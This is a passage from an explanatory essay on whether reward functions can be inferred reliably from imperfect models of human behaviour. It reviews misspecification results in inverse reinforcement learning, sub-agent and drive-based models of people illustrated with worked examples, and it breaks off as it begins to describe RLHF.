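Some human models contain large errors, such as leaving out procrastination altogether when modelling Alice, but even a careful model will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate human model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function. If it is, mis-specification may be manageable, because inferences will steadily improve as psychology does. But if a slight error in the model can badly distort the reward function, the problem may be practically insurmountable. Theorems and experiments from 2021 to 2024 seem to conflict on this question, largely because they are based on different assumptions about how much the learner already knows.

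### Mistakes that do no harm

In 2022, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what it means for a human model to be robust to a mistake. They treat a human model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let f be the model the learner assumes, g the way the person really behaves, and R* the person's true reward function. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_h for which

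f(R_h) = g(R*)

The assumed model, f, is robust to this mistake if every such R_h is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. It must also lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and be able to explain every policy the person might follow. Skalse and Abate treat R_h and R* as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

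The Boltzmann-rational model is robust by the weaker standard whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. The exact frequencies don't matter. This guarantee doesn't cover the customer who presses the coffee button out of habit, because the drink she takes most often is not the one she prefers.

By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β. Suppose a customer values coffee at 2, tea at 1.5 and water at 0. She would rather have tea every day (1.5) than toss a coin between coffee and water (1 on average). She chooses coffee 74% of the time, tea 16% and water 10%. A learner that assumes β = 1 will infer from these frequencies that she values tea only 0.5 more than water. It correctly infers that she likes coffee best but wrongly concludes that she would prefer the coin toss to daily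 tea.

The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any mistake by either standard. The maximum-entropy model comes between the two. It describes someone who maximises expected reward plus α times a bonus for keeping her choices varied. For a single choice this gives the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, but over several steps it favours situations with more options. With α = 1, she would rather enter a room with ten drinks worth 0.9 each than one with a single drink worth 1, because the ten drinks together count as 0.9 + ln 10, or about 3.2. By the stricter standard, this model is robust only to a wrong α.

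### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also proved that none of these models is robust, by either standard, to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function.

A woman can stay at home, which is worth 0, or visit a friend. The journey has a reward of −8.1, and the visit, one step later, has a reward of 10. Her discount factor is 0.91, so going is worth −8.1 + 0.91 × 10 = 1. With β = 1, she goes 73% of the time. The learner knows β but assumes a discount factor of 0.90, so it looks for a journey reward a and a visit reward b that satisfy a + 0.90b = 1. The table gives three of the many solutions.

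| Journey (a) | Visit (b) | Value of going at 0.90 | Value of going at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 181 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

All three explain her behaviour perfectly. The first is nearly right. The third implies that she loves the journey and dreads the visit, and that at her real discount factor she should stay at home. A learner with the right discount factor couldn't separate a from b either, but the value of going would be exactly 1 under all its solutions. With the wrong discount factor, the value differs from 1 by 0.01 × b, which is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the later reward. Making the error in the discount factor ten times smaller doesn't solve the problem, because a visit reward ten times larger produces the same error in the value.

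An assistant that kept the wrong discount factor and faced the same decision would still choose well, since a + 0.90b = 1 implies that going is better. The two mistakes cancel until somebody corrects the discount factor but keeps the reward function.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a reward function with nearly correct policies. They could not test this with their definition, because it treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced that definition with a distance between reward functions.

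Comparing reward numbers directly is misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't affect any decision, while valuing coffee 0.01 above tea instead of 0.01 below it barely changes the numbers but reverses the choice. The STARC measure first removes differences that never affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as those from moving reward between steps with discounting accounted for. It then rescales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that prefers some policies to others is 0.5 away from one that is indifferent between all policies. If the distance is small, acting on the wrong reward function loses at most a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

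With this measure, Skalse and Abate proved that their earlier expectation fails in the worst case. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 on the distance holds for every reward function. This applies to all three standard models in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

The same is true of a wrong transition function. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and a person behaves as though the action were worth 1. A learner that assumes the action always succeeds will conclude that success is worth 1. But success could be worth 3 and failure −1, or success −1 and failure 3, since both average 1. If the success rate the learner assumes is only slightly wrong, the rewards have to be larger to produce a reversal, as in the visit example.

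A third theorem concerns small changes in the observed policy itself. With β = 1, a customer who values coffee 0.01 above tea takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 below tea takes it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can rule this out. Requiring the rewards to be large doesn't help, because large rewards can nearly cancel and leave a person almost indifferent. This theorem is less worrying than the other two, because STARC rescales every reward function to the same size and so counts the reversal of a tiny preference as a complete error, even though the customer would lose only 0.01 by getting the wrong drink.

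All three are worst-case results, in which one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. If the learner in the visit example were restricted to rewards between −10 and 10, every solution would give going a value between 0.9 and 1.1 at her real discount factor, and none would imply staying at home. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such a restriction could avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set has to contain the true reward function. They still conclude that their results are a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want.

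### When the error stays proportional

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a worst case. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines the reward, with low numbers better when θ is close to 0 and high numbers better when it is close to 1. The learner sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is close to 1.

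But suppose θ is actually close to 0, and the person has a bias that makes her a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the assumed model describes her behaviour almost exactly. Yet 1 is still her most likely choice, because the probability density is highest there. Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a bias for any set of observations when the possible actions form a continuous range. The inferred parameter is then wrong by a large part of its possible range.

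They consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to match the exact actions the learner happened to observe. A typical sample of this person's choices would consist almost entirely of ordinary ones and would point to the right θ. The visit example is more troubling because it needs no unusual data and the error persists however long the learner watches.

Hong and colleagues then give a condition that rules out their worst case. They require the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c as the parameters change. They prove that

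expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where the KL divergence is the one from the person's real policy to the assumed model, both at the true parameters, averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters that fit best. At the true parameters, the assumed model's loss of log-probability per observation is the KL divergence. No parameters can reduce this loss below zero, so the best fit improves on the true parameters by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance d from the best fit lose at least (c/2)·d² compared with it. When d is the distance to the true parameters, (c/2)·d² therefore can't exceed the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

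The maximum squared error is proportional to the KL divergence, so improving the model always tightens the guarantee, but the maximum error shrinks more slowly than the divergence. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows an error of up to 0.2, and a divergence one hundredth as large still allows an error of up to 0.02.

The condition roughly means that if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer chocolate to vanilla, raising that reward further never makes them switch back. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this natural-sounding condition. In a grid of nine squares, going up from the centre is the best move when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Skalse and Abate criticise the condition as opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

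For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the discount factor) / [(1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor)]

With five actions, rewards of up to 4, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true factor of 0.97, this comes to about 670. If the parameter is known to lie between 1 and 4, its squared error can't exceed 9, so the combined bounds add information only if c is above about 150. The optimistic case therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

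### The experiments of Hong and colleagues

The first experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 squares, with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava worth 0. Each move had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The learner was given every reward except the goal's, which it had to infer within the range 1 to 4. It assumed a noisily optimal person with the right discount factor, 0.98, and accurate beliefs about the risk of slipping. The simulated people either underestimated that risk, and so headed for the goal too readily, or discounted too heavily, and so settled for the nearer reward. In both cases, the error in the inferred value rose with the KL divergence between the simulated person's policy and the one the learner assumed, and small divergences gave small errors.

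The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how a simulated pilot flew. Some pilots were wrong about how strongly the engines push sideways, and others were still learning the game. Hong and colleagues repeated each test on 10 separate samples of 10,000 observations. The pattern was the same as in the grids.

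Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The people tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that treated these flights as near-optimal would infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues gradually mixed the imitated human policy into the learner's model, and the inferred position became more accurate as the model did. They saw no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

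This is useful evidence about real human mistakes, but the test was easy in two ways. The learner had to infer only one number in each experiment. The human model also improved by moving straight towards the observed behaviour, so the experiments didn't test models that are equally close to that behaviour but wrong in a different direction.

### Assuming the wrong set of options

The learner was wrong about the customer's options when it didn't know that the drinks machine had run out of tea. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error separately in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

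Freedman and colleagues classified such errors by how the assumed options overlap with the real ones, and by whether the option that is best for the person was really available to her. They tested each class in 24 cases on simulated 20-by-20 grids, where the person always chose the best route among her real options. The table shows the average regret, the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the real options.

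| Assumed options compared with the real ones | Was the best option really available? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong belief often didn't change the robot's best route. One of the 24 cases in the last row had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for about half of that row's average.

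The negative figure means that a wrong assumption can help. At the machine with no tea, the learner wrongly assumes that tea is available, so each purchase of coffee persuades it that the customer prefers coffee. If she does, the wrong assumption has made the learner's estimate more accurate. Freedman and colleagues prove that these gains and losses cancel exactly, on average, if the person would choose the same option from the real and assumed sets of options, and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one. Neither condition holds when the machine has run out of the customer's favourite drink.

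The case in the last row of the table is the most dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst of the options the learner considers. Suppose a customer likes tea best, then coffee, then soup, and the machine offers only coffee and soup. She takes coffee. A learner that thinks she chose between coffee and tea wrongly infers that she prefers coffee to tea. A learner that thinks all three were available makes the same mistake but correctly infers that she prefers coffee to soup. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of assuming more options, although the fourth row shows that this reduces the danger without removing it.

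One experiment gave the simulated person a realistic bias. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she never considered a route that stayed clear of the lava but didn't reach the goal. The robot inferred her values as if she had considered and rejected that route. This one wrong assumption produced a regret of 0.666 in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

### Why irrational people can reveal more

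Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational behaviour can make values easier to infer, provided the learner has the right model of the irrationality. A perfectly rational customer always buys coffee, whether she values it 1 unit or 2 units above tea. A Boltzmann-rational customer buys it more often if the difference is 2 units, so a learner that knows β can tell which value is correct. Chan and colleagues prove that there are decision problems with any number of possible reward functions in which rational behaviour reveals nothing about which is true, while a learner can identify the true one exactly from the full Boltzmann policy.

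One study simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The learner always had the correct model of the person. For seven of the eight kinds, at the most favourable settings, it inferred rewards better from 30-step records of irrational people than from those of rational people. The exception was a model in which people weigh losses and gains unequally. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the results show that irrationality can help but don't show that it usually does.

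In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of their reward function. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner typically assigned the true reward function a probability of 50% when drivers planned three steps ahead, but only 25%, no better than guessing, when they planned seven.

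This advantage disappears when the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically irrational person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one case, as in the chocolate and champagne example, the Boltzmann learner overvalued a small nearby reward because it assumed the person had more foresight than they did.

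A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. When the learner assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it still did better in many cases than with the Boltzmann model. It even did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon. However, all these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model to benefit from people's irrationality, as opposed to limiting its harm.

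### Which assumptions hold for real people

A small change to the visit example shows that the theorems about discounting and the experiments of Hong and colleagues are compatible. Suppose the learner already knows that the journey has a reward of −8.1 and has to infer only the value of the visit. It solves −8.1 + 0.90b = 1 and gets b = 10.1 instead of 10, an error of about 1%. The same mistake allowed a complete reversal when both rewards were unknown.

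Hong and colleagues assume that only one parameter setting fits the data best, and they left one number unknown in each experiment. Skalse and Abate let the reward of every step vary freely, so many reward functions fit equally well, and a small mistake in the human model can separate candidates that would otherwise have agreed. A person's values are closer to the second case. Nobody can specify everything someone cares about except for one unknown number, although designers can come close in a narrow task such as finding a landing pad.

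Other assumptions in the pessimistic results are less realistic. A person is unlikely to have a bias that happens to match a learner's data to within a trillionth, and few people have enormous rewards on successive steps that almost cancel. A learner whose prior favours moderate rewards would give little weight to the reward function that assigns 181 to the journey and −200 to the visit. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward function probably belongs to some restricted set, and the learner searches within that set, a guarantee for the set applies with the same probability as the true function belonging to it. But such a prior is also an assumption about people and can be wrong.

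The optimistic results apply to models that are already close to the person's behaviour, which is also hard to achieve. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary fairly widely, so a learner's discount factor could easily be wrong by much more than 0.01. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a learner can still learn from the behaviour despite such an error if it has identified the right kind of bias. If it has treated a systematic bias as random noise, it may do better to ignore the behaviour.

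## Modelling a human as sub-agents or as a hypothalamus

A learner can avoid mistaking a systematic bias for noise if its human model includes the bias. Some theorists include it by modelling the person as sub-agents, each with its own goals. A designer could instead simplify the model by counting only innate drives, such as hunger and thirst, as values. The two approaches lead to very different interpretations of the same behaviour.

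### Three readings of one lunch record

Nora, an invented office worker, chooses between salad and cake every working day. On half the days she orders ahead in the morning and picks salad 80% of the time. On the other half she decides at the counter and picks salad 30% of the time. She is equally hungry in both settings.

Log loss measures how well a model predicts her choices. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to whatever she chose, so lower is better. Her choices are partly random, so a model that uses only the setting can't score below 0.556 in the long run.

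The first model gives each dish one fixed utility, ignores the setting, and assumes that Nora is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The best fit puts salad's utility only 0.2 above cake's, so the model describes someone who is close to indifferent and picks salad 55% of the time in any setting.

The second model contains a planner, which prefers salad by an amount A, and an impulsive sub-agent, which prefers cake by an amount B. The planner has a share w of the influence over her choice, and this share changes with the setting:

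ln[P(salad) / P(cake)] = w · A − (1 − w) · B

To match her behaviour, the left-hand side must equal 1.39 when she orders ahead in the morning and −0.85 when she orders at the counter. With A = B = 2, the planner must have 85% of the influence in the morning and 29% at the counter.

The third model is hypothalamus-only, named after the brain region that regulates hunger and thirst. It counts only innate drives as Nora's values. Cake supplies more energy than salad, so the model can never rank cake below salad. Her hunger is the same in both settings, so the model also predicts the same frequency of each choice in both. Since she picks salad more often than cake overall, the model fits her choices best when it gives each food a 50% chance every time.

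| Human model | Predicted salad, ordering ahead | Predicted salad, at the counter | Log loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed utility | 55% | 55% | 0.688 |
| Planner and impulsive sub-agent | 80% | 30% | 0.556 |
| Drives only | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |

If the models start at even odds, then after 100 typical lunches the odds are about 570,000 to 1 in favour of the sub-agent model over the fixed utility, and less than 2 to 1 in favour of the fixed utility over the drives-only model.

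The drives-only model is more dangerous if its noise level can differ between settings. It can then match the 30% at the counter exactly and treat only the morning orders as coin tosses. Its log loss falls to 0.652, and 100 lunches now favour it over the fixed utility by about 37 to 1. A learner choosing between those two models would conclude that Nora acts on her values at the counter and orders carelessly in the morning, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might replace her salads with cake.

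### When the parts bargain

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the outcome of bargaining between parts of a mind need not maximise any utility function. He tentatively suggests that the brain runs many subprograms, each of which tracks one variable, from something as simple as hunger to something as complicated as social status. These subprograms create pressure to act when their variables stray from a desired level. A utility function might describe one of these subprograms well but not the whole person.

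His example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Nora's case, her planner might choose between allowing small treats and imposing a strict diet, while her impulsive part chooses between keeping to small treats and bingeing. If neither part can rely on the other, she ends up with strict diets and binges. With the payoffs from the earlier games, each part gets 1 when both could have had 2. An agent that maximised any function that rises with both payoffs would never choose this outcome.

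Voting can also produce choices that no utility function explains. Say Nora has three parts and the canteen adds soup to the menu. One part ranks the dishes salad, cake, soup; another ranks them cake, soup, salad; and the last ranks them soup, salad, cake. A majority then prefers salad to cake, cake to soup, and soup to salad. If she has a salad, she would pay a penny to swap it for soup, another to swap the soup for cake, and a third to get her salad back.

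Kulveit doesn't claim that people always behave like this. If one part dominates, or if the parts trade with each other, the person may look much like a utility maximiser, at least for a time. He expects people to be most coherent in narrow domains. But when the parts disagree, asking people what they want is risky, because the way a system asks can give one part more influence than another. For example, a system that can choose when to ask Nora about lunch can largely determine her answer.

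Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, accepted the broad conclusion but disputed the argument. Kulveit had based his account on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and acts to make the predictions come true. Demski replied that this theory gives no special reason to expect incoherent choices, since some versions of it reproduce ordinary expected-utility planning exactly. Kulveit answered that evolution adds fixed targets to the predictive system, such as not being hungry, and that the conflict comes from these targets.

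Demski also thought it would be good news if the mind turned out to be a collection of agents, each with its own utility function. A system could then serve all of them, if we found a fair way to divide utility between them. For Nora, we could score each part's favourite dish 1 and its least favourite 0. Salad and cake then tie with a total of 1 each. If a salad with a small slice of cake were worth 0.7 to each part, it would win with 1.4.

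This is an attractive answer to the problem of conflict, and it doesn't require Nora's past behaviour to be coherent. But the learner must know what the parts are and how much each values every option.

### Planners, doers and several goals

Economists have used a two-part model of the person since 1981, when Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published their planner-doer model. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) presents it as an account of self-control problems, which stop people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work out what those plans are. The doer cares only about the present, while the planner cares about the person's whole lifetime. Thaler and Shefrin used the model to explain why people like arrangements that restrict their own later choices. They wrote that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences, which is a weaker claim than saying two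 agents exist.

IRL methods that infer several goals treat the goal behind each record as another latent variable. A typical method starts by guessing, say, two reward functions. It then calculates the probability that each goal produced each record, and re-estimates each reward function, weighting each record by that probability. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method can learn from records that aren't labelled with the goal that produced them, but only if each record is long enough to indicate the goal. Suppose the learner doesn't know when Nora ordered. If each record is a single lunch, the method can't detect two goals, because an equal mixture of 80% and 30% yields salad 55% of the time, just as a single goal could. If each record is a pair of lunches from the same setting, both are salad in 36.5% of pairs, compared with 30.25% for someone with a constant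 55% chance. Working out both frequencies and how often each applies takes at least three lunches per record. With ten, the method can sort most records correctly. For example, if its current estimates are 80% and 30%, it gives a record with seven salads a 96% chance of coming from the first goal.

The method can also infer separate goals for someone whose preferences change gradually. If Nora's chance of choosing salad fell smoothly from 80% the day before to 30% at the counter, two goals would fit better than one, and three better than two. More data could justify adding still more goals, even though Nora doesn't switch between separate goals.

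### The same choices from one person

A model with no sub-agents fits Nora's record just as well. Its single agent prefers salad by 1.39 when ordering ahead and cake by 0.85 at the counter. It gives the same probabilities as the model with a planner and an impulsive part, so its log loss is also 0.556, and no number of lunches in these two settings could distinguish the models. Hyperbolic discounting could also produce the reversal, and so could stable preferences if the salads had wilted by noon and Nora could see this at the counter.

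Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe a single agent whose valuations depend on its internal state. Their framework builds on the older idea that animals act to bring bodily variables back to desired levels, or setpoints. With two needs, the agent tries to reduce

distance = √[(food shortfall)² + (water shortfall)²]

An animal that is short of 1 unit of food and 4 of water is at a distance of 4.12 from its set point. A unit of food would reduce this to 4.00 and a unit of water to 3.16, so it drinks. After three drinks the shortfalls are equal, and food is as attractive as water. A single formula produces this behaviour, though an observer might describe it as a thirsty part gradually losing control to a hungry one.

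Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn further setpoints for things such as financial stability, physical health and moral worth. Such a model could fit Nora if seeing cake raised the amount of pleasure she was aiming for.

A good fit also doesn't determine whose wishes should count. Each row of this table reproduces her choices exactly. The last column gives the dish she would favour if both parts had equal influence.

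| Planner's preference for salad (A) | Impulsive part's preference for cake (B) | Planner's influence, ordering ahead | Planner's influence, at the counter | Favoured under equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 85% | 29% | Neither |
| 4 | 1 | 48% | 3% | Salad |
| 1.5 | 4 | 98% | 57% | Cake |

This is a serious difficulty for Demski's fair division, because Nora's choices don't reveal the strengths it would have to balance. Other data could narrow them down. For example, Nora might be able to pay in the morning to have cake removed from the counter, which would raise her chance of eating salad from 30% to 100%. Removing the cake would be worth 0.7 × A to the planner, or 1.4 units in the first row and 2.8 in the second. Given a known exchange rate between money and utility, the most she would pay would reveal A.

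But a single agent that foresaw its own change of preference would also pay, so the payment wouldn't prove that a planner exists. It also wouldn't show that the planner is right. Nora's morning orders may come from calm thought about her health, or from a worry about her weight that she would be better off without. A learner that sides with the planner because planners sound sensible has made a value judgement that the data don't support.

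### What the hypothalamus regulates

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, thirst, salt balance, body temperature and hormones. Its AgRP neurons monitor energy stores. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains that leptin, a hormone from fat cells, reduces food-seeking and makes these neurons less active. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that experimentally stimulating the neurons drives animals to eat, while inhibiting them reduces feeding.

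*A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) reports that AgRP neurons track the body's need for food, while a second group of cells tracks the motivation to eat. Even for hunger, a designer who wanted to read a person's values from the hypothalamus would have to decide which of the two signals to use.

One way to turn a drive into a reward function is to reward whatever brings the body closer to its setpoint. Suppose the setpoint for sodium is 10 and a salty mouthful adds 2. The mouthful puts an animal already at 10 over the setpoint by 2, so the reward is −2. If the animal is at 4, the mouthful cuts its shortfall from 6 to 4, so the reward is +2. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds such a drive function to a reinforcement learning agent to model how the need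 for sodium and its taste work together.

### How drives train learned motives

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) explains how such drives could produce motives with no obvious connection to the body. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem and has mostly innate circuits.

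A thought such as "I'll get some cake" arises in the cortex, and learned predictors assess it. The main one predicts the thought's valence, which is roughly how good or bad an idea it is. Hundreds of others predict bodily reactions such as salivation. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with the current state of the body and sends back the actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. The actual valence also trains the main predictor, so thoughts that resemble earlier rewarding ones later seem more appealing.

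In one of Byrnes's examples, someone spell-checks a cover letter because the person they want to date has told them to get a proper job first. The appeal, or valence, of the romance has spread back through several steps to a dull task. The racing heart and blushing have not spread with it, because predictions of bodily reactions fade within seconds of delay or distraction, while valence lasts much longer.

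This difference could explain Nora's lunches without any sub-agents. In the morning, the thought of cake at noon has some valence but doesn't make her mouth water. At the counter it does, and the Steering Subsystem responds to that. Byrnes warns elsewhere against treating the two subsystems as rival agents and compares them to interconnected gears in one machine. The Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world or make plans, and the Learning Subsystem can't hold on to a thought that the Steering Subsystem rejects.

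### Rats that had only known salt as disgusting

An experiment on rats gives some support to the idea that innate circuits can overrule learned values. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested 12 rats in a chamber with levers that slid out of the walls. One lever always came before a squirt into the rat's mouth of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. Another came before sugar water, and nothing followed the third. The rats didn't need to press anything. They soon learned to retreat from the salt lever and to approach and nibble the sugar lever.

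After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers again, without salt or sugar. Although the rats had only ever found salt disgusting, they went to the salt lever on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. The experiment showed an immediate response to the lever the next day, whereas Byrnes writes that the rats changed almost instantly after the injection.

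When the rats tasted the salt again later that day, they mostly reacted with pleasure. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the lever. The group was small, but *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes similar results from several earlier studies, in which salt-deficient rats sought out a sour or bitter taste that experimenters had once mixed with salt.

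Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates the value of a cue whenever the animal meets it. Leaving out later rewards, their formula is

value of the cue = learned value + ln κ

where κ depends on the state of the body and equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned. With a learned value of −2, a κ of 1 leaves the cue at −2, while a κ of 100 raises it to +2.6. The formula fits only if κ applies specifically to salt, since the sugar lever did not become more attractive.

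A learner that watched only the training sessions would have concluded that the rats dislike the salt lever, and further sessions would have made it more certain. A drives-only learner would have predicted the reversal, because the sodium drive assigns opposite rewards in the two states.

The same drives-only learner would also misinterpret an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes compares with this one. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters later tested them when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty, did favour the lever. A drives-only learner would have to conclude that the first group was not very thirsty, when those rats had never learned how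 satisfying sugar water is to a thirsty rat.

Byrnes suggests that timing explains the difference between the two experiments. The salt arrived in the rat's mouth as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related test, rats that had learned to get food while very hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but rarely opened the flap. The smell of food behind the flap might explain that result, but a later experiment also found that prior experience mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

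Dickinson noticed something similar in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next day he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

### Innate drives or learned concepts

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, agrees with Byrnes that innate rewards train the brain, but thinks they have much less control over adult values. He thinks human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and culture. The cortex learns these concepts largely by prediction, much as a language model does, and the brain's reward system then attaches good or bad associations to them. These associations spread between concepts that often occur together, which Millidge thinks is how propaganda works. He calls this account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

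According to Millidge, innate rewards strongly influence people who are hungry or in danger, but give little direction to people whose basic needs are met. Such people often ask themselves what they should do, and they get the answer from their culture. The cortex can also send signals to the reward system and so help train itself.

Byrnes argues that every motive must ultimately get its appeal from an innate drive. He asks why a hunger striker cares about freedom instead of ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. If the striker values freedom for the sake of something else, the same question applies to that. He also points out that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. He thinks some innate drives are social, and he expects friendship and a sense of justice to depend on those.

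The MuZero comparison is good evidence about systems that learn only from reward, but weaker evidence about the cortex, which also learns by prediction. A language model trained only to predict text can continue a story about someone pursuing a goal, and Millidge thinks people can plan similarly, by imagining what a person with a given value would do. But his account doesn't explain why people adopt the values of their own group rather than those of a group they despise, when they can predict both. An innate desire for the approval of certain people would explain this, so Byrnes better explains what makes values motivating. Millidge's account better explains why people with much the same drives end up with such different values.

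The two accounts would lead a designer to look for different evidence. On Byrnes's view, a learner needs to know the social drives and how a lifetime of experience has trained them, while on Millidge's it needs above all to know the person's culture. Neither view supports a hypothalamus-only model. Byrnes traces values to drives, but he doesn't claim that a list of drives describes what a person values.

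### A fast, a promise and a sacrifice

The hypothalamus-only model is a useful test case because its hypothesis class is narrow. It can explain a surprising choice only by changing the strength of a drive or adding noise. Consider a woman who fasts from dawn to sunset with food within reach. If eating is worth 2 more to her than not eating, and β = 1, the model gives a 12% chance that she refuses any one opportunity to eat. If she has 14 opportunities during the day, the chance that she refuses them all is about one in nine trillion. The learner would therefore infer that she was hardly hungry, and then have to explain the large meal she eats at sunset. If it could measure her hunger directly, it would have to treat her behaviour as noise instead. It could not conclude in either case that she was hungry and fasting on purpose, so an assistant that relied on it might keep offering her food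 during the fast.

A promise causes a different problem, because it changes what someone does without changing the state of their body. A man gets out of a warm bed on a wet Saturday to help a friend move house, as he promised, and the friend buys pizza. The learner can explain the trip by the pizza, and would then predict that he will stay at home next time if somebody delivers one. On another wet Saturday, he is equally tired and hungry but has made no promise, and he stays in bed. A model based only on his bodily state must predict the same behaviour on both mornings. Juechems and Summerfield find it hard to treat moral attitudes as just another feature of the environment, and give the related example of a committed vegetarian, to whom a hamburger is worth less however hungry they are.

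If a hungry parent gives the last of the food to a child, the learner would infer that the parent had little appetite, and an assistant dividing up the next delivery might give the parent less. This mistake is easier to repair than the other two. Byrnes notes that researchers have found cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, so a longer list of drives could include care for one's young. But that wouldn't explain someone who donates a kidney to a stranger. The designer could add a general drive to help others, but the learner would then need to know whom this donor has come to care about and why, which depends on what she has learned during her life.

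## The human model in language-model training

Companies that train chatbots on people's judgements usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which treats all the raters as one slightly erratic judge with a single scale of value. They don't try to list a rater's drives or sub-agents.

### How the training works

RLHF starts with a base model, a language model trained to predict text. It writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many comparisons, the developers fit a reward model, usually another neural network, which gives each answer a score r. They link the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

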